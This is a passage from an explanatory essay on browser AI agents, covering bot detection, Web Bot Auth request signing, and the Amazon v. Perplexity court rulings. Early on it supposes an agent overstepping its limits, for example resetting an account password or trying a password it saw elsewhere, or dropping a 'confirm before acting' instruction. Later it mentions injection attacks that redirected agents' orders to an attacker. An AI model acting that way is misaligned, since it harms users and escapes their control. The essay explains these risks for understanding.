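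An agent can also overstep its instructions during a long task, even with no attacker involved. When it runs out of room for its conversation, it has to summarise the earlier part. Li and colleagues warn that the summary may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The agent then continues as if the user had never given it.

A script's mistakes are easier to trace than an agent's. If a script's author enters the wrong customer number, the script will download the wrong invoice every month until somebody corrects that line. An agent might download the right invoice for months and then find that the site has logged it out. It could then ask the user for help, try a password it has seen elsewhere, or reset the account's password. No developer wrote those steps, so nobody could have found them by reading the program beforehand. Adding an instruction that forbids password resets would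 not cover other steps the agent might try.

Checks on outgoing actions, such as Anthropic's auto mode, can catch overreach as well as injections. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) provides 324 labelled examples for testing such checks, with separate categories for unsafe actions and actions unrelated to the request. The distinction is useful because some overreach, such as changing an unrelated setting, may do no visible harm at the time.

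An agent's ability to depart from a plan can also prevent harm. A booking script that never reads the client's record would always reserve the hot tub for Mei, but an agent might notice the problem and ask.

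## How websites and courts treat agents acting for users

When an agent places an order through a customer's own browser, the shop receives the customer's login, saved card and usual network address. The request does not have to show that a model chose the product. If the agent buys the wrong thing, or an attacker has made it change the delivery address, the customer may well ask the shop for a refund. Shops therefore have reason to want to know when an agent is placing the order, and some want to keep agents out.

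### How sites tell people from bots

The oldest way for a website to turn away bots is the robots.txt file, whose rules address crawlers by name. Modern Retail (2025) reported that in November 2025 Amazon added a rule against ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch live information when answering people's questions. Amazon had already listed the crawler that collects OpenAI's training material. According to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*, such a listing isn't legally binding, so a bot can ignore it.

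The file also works only if the software identifies itself. Browsers and crawlers do this in the user-agent string, a short line of text they send with each request. An ordinary browser's string gives its name and version. Nothing in a user-agent string proves who sent the request.

Websites monitor what visitors do. Rate limits cap how many pages a visitor can request in a given time. Behavioural checks measure signs such as click timing and pointer movement, and the site may show a puzzle to a visitor that looks automated. A site can also be more suspicious of traffic from a data centre than from a home connection.

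These methods work best when people and bots behave differently. A typical scraper requests many pages quickly and has no account, while a typical customer logs in and looks at a few pages. An agent in the customer's browser does the same as the customer, but a model decides what to click. If the site blocks the agent as a bot, it turns away a paying customer, but if it treats the agent as a person, it relies on safeguards such as confirmation screens, which Hossen's misled agents clicked through. The customer may choose a product and then leave the checkout to the agent, so neither "person" nor "bot" would describe the whole visit.

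### Signed requests

Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, agents would prove who operates them. The operator creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a standard address on its website. For each page the agent requests, the operator's software uses the private key to sign part of the request, including the site's name and an expiry time. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature, which only someone with the private key could have produced. The signature expires after a short time and isn't valid on other sites.

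Cloudflare, which provides security services to many websites, proposed the request-signing system in 2025 and wrote the early drafts with an engineer from Google. OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT agent with it. Amazon's cloud business offers signing to developers who run browser agents on its servers, and Visa built its protocol for shopping agents on the same method.

Signing requests is easiest for remote agents, because the operator can keep the private key on its own servers. An agent in a user's browser sends its requests from the user's computer, so the operator would have to either store a key there, where somebody might copy it, or sign each request remotely, which could reveal the user's browsing to the operator.

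A valid signature also doesn't show whether the user wanted the action. If a comment on a page hijacks an agent, the agent's next request will carry the same signature as any other. Web Bot Auth doesn't supply the list of authorised actions that protected the service in Hossen's experiment. But a site that knows it is dealing with an agent can take precautions, such as sending a code to the customer's phone before changing a delivery address. It can also record that an agent made the change, which would help any later investigation.

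The main objection is that if every agent identifies itself with a signature, a site can admit its own agent and refuse its competitors' agents. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* describes critics' fear that disclosure rules will protect such companies from competition. Small developers also worry that if sites accept only agents on a list kept by a large security company, a person running an open-source agent at home may struggle to get on it.

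### The suit over Comet

This disagreement reached the courts on 4 November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon had asked Perplexity about a year earlier to stop using AI agents on its site, and Perplexity had agreed but then started again with Comet. Amazon wanted Comet to use a user-agent string that would show when its assistant was active. Perplexity declined because Amazon had said it would use the string to block the assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter before suing.

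Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access it had, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that she considered the question close but thought Amazon was likely to win. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, paused it for the length of the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

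In the appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to hold back rival AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supported Perplexity, while the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, supported Amazon. At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old law to AI agents (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

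### Who accesses the site

The three judges vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Judge Milan Smith's opinion depends on how Comet works, and takes its clearest description from the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests a page from Amazon. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for using the page. The browser then carries out those instructions, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

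The court found that Perplexity itself didn't communicate directly with Amazon's servers. It then asked whether Perplexity used the assistant as a tool to gain access. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. The customer was the one using it, so the customer accessed Amazon with its help.

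The deciding point was that the customer, not Perplexity, was using the assistant. Calling the assistant a tool would not by itself have cleared Perplexity, because a company can use a tool to break into a computer. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's citation of the legal definition of "whoever", which includes companies.

The point most open to dispute was whether Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they directed what the assistant did in customers' accounts. That description of a browser agent is accurate, since a user may ask for a pair of shoes without choosing any of the clicks. The judges accepted that Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but held that this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. They relied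 on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that treated access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder.

The court was also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for private suits, and courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had violated the CFAA, its customers might have committed a crime by helping. The judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser. They rejected the claim under California law on similar grounds. The California law defines access more broadly, but it still applies to the person who gains access or causes it.

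### How the ruling fits with scraping law

Courts had spent years deciding when collecting data from a website counts as hacking. The table compares the main cases with Amazon's, using the summary in Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

| Case | What the software did | Whose computers contacted the site | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) | Used people's accounts with their permission and sent messages | The court assumed that Power's did | Power was liable |
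| *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) | Scraped public profiles | hiQ's | Scraping public data was not access without authorisation |
| *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) | Collected data that Meta had already sent to users' browsers | The users' | The browser extension did not access Meta's servers |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | Read pages and acted in customers' accounts | The customers' | Perplexity probably did not access Amazon's servers |

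The hiQ decision could not settle the Comet dispute, because Comet worked in password-protected accounts and hiQ collected pages that anyone could open. It does show that a company that wins under the CFAA may still lose for breaking a site's user agreement. After the case returned to the lower court, the judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. hiQ ended the case by accepting a permanent ban and $500,000 in damages.

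*Power Ventures* is much closer to Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Power ran a service that brought people's social-media accounts together, and its users had willingly shared their Facebook logins. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power carried on. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the holding as allowing a site to withdraw a company's permission to enter even when users still consent. On that reasoning, Amazon's letter would seem to have ended any permission Perplexity had.

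The 2026 judges avoided that result by separating authorisation from access. They said the earlier court had focused on whether Power had permission and had assumed that Power was the one gaining access. In Comet's case, they found that Perplexity hadn't gained access, so its lack of permission didn't matter under the CFAA.

The distinction is narrow. A user might get the same shopping help from an agent in a local or remote browser, but the developer's computers contact the shop only when the browser is remote. The developer of a remote agent such as ChatGPT agent could therefore face the question that Perplexity avoided. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' sites.

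That advice is in tension with Trail of Bits' suggestion of a separate browser without the user's logins, which a remote browser can provide. The ruling gives companies a reason to run agents on the user's computer instead. A separate browser profile on that computer could meet both aims, but most people would have to set it up themselves.

### What the court left open

The judges ruled only on the injunction, based on the evidence available at that stage, and sent the case back to the lower court. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Another appeals court could read the CFAA differently.

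They also left other legal claims open, saying in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Wilson Sonsini adds two possible claims against developers: trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here servers) and tortious interference, which can include persuading someone to break a contract.

A contract claim depends on who agreed to the contract. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that Amazon's rules on agents bind users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not companies such as Perplexity. If so, the customers are the ones breaking the rules. Amazon might not want to sue them, but it could close their accounts.

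Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, sees no easy solution. If every site's terms can forbid agents, people risk breaking a contract whenever they use one without first checking those terms. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and sites need legal power to keep out hostile visitors. Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what agent companies do for their users. A company may do so much that a judge treats it as the site's visitor, but nobody yet knows how much that would take.

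### Amazon's case and Perplexity's

Amazon's first argument for controlling agents' access to its site is security. In its petition for a rehearing, filed on 18 August, it warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that site owners are best placed to guard against the harm agents do. It has also argued that agents make shopping and customer service worse. Amazon can see a customer's order history and delivery details, which an outside agent may overlook when it chooses a product.

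The judges found the evidence for this thin. They called the damage to the shopping experience abstract and thought customers would blame the assistant they had chosen. Bristows' *Agentic AI* reports that they also called the cyber-risk argument "weak", because Amazon had offered little evidence that the assistant endangered its systems.

That finding covered only Amazon's evidence and did not settle whether browser agents are safe in general. Researchers had already hijacked Comet in demonstrations, and in August Zenity made the Atlas browser place an Amazon order for delivery to an attacker's address. Such attacks support Amazon's concern for its customers but are weaker evidence of a danger to its servers. Blocking agents from one shop would also leave the customer's email and bank accounts exposed.

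Perplexity argues that people may choose how they use their own accounts. It says an agent has the user's permissions, so a shop that serves the user should serve the agent too. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity compared its assistant with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a traditional browser, and that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper. The court didn't decide which comparison was right.

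User choice matters most when the shop's interests differ from the customer's. A person comparing prices may want an agent that ignores sponsored products, while Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars from advertising that an agent's user may never see. SiliconANGLE suggested that this revenue could be central to the dispute. The judges wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

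But a user's consent doesn't settle every objection. Power's users had consented too, and a customer can't consent on behalf of a seller who receives a false cancellation or a bank that has to reverse a fraudulent payment. Consent also doesn't justify an agent hiding what it is. Perplexity's best reason for not identifying Comet was that Amazon would then block it. The security argument supports disclosure better than a complete ban, since a shop that recognises an agent can add checks and keep the customer. Disclosure would be easier to accept if it didn't immediately get agents blocked, but neither the ruling nor Web Bot Auth limits what a site may do once an agent identifies itself.

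### After the ruling

Amazon argued in its petition that the judges should have deferred to the lower court's findings of fact and that they had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court rejected the petition on 10 September, so the August ruling stood.

Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon alleges that Perplexity told the judges something its own servers contradicted. The accusation isn't a court finding, but the August ruling relied on a particular account of how Comet connects to Amazon, so evidence that the account was wrong could reopen the CFAA question.

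The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new personal assistant from Meta. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use." Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon compared agents with food-delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it said should work openly and respect a business's decision not to take part.

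Amazon also said that Muse didn't identify itself, appeared to capture and store customers' login details, and scraped data from their accounts. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant couldn't see passwords or payment details, which Meta kept in secure storage for the agent to use. Amazon's claim about login details doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because a system can store a password without showing it to the model. If Muse visits Amazon from Meta's computers, however, Meta could not rely on the fact that protected Perplexity.

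*Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) notes that Muse had no user-agent name for Amazon to list in robots.txt. Amazon blocked it anyway, so a large company can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't declare itself. A small shop may be unable to do this, and would gain more from a common way to identify agents.
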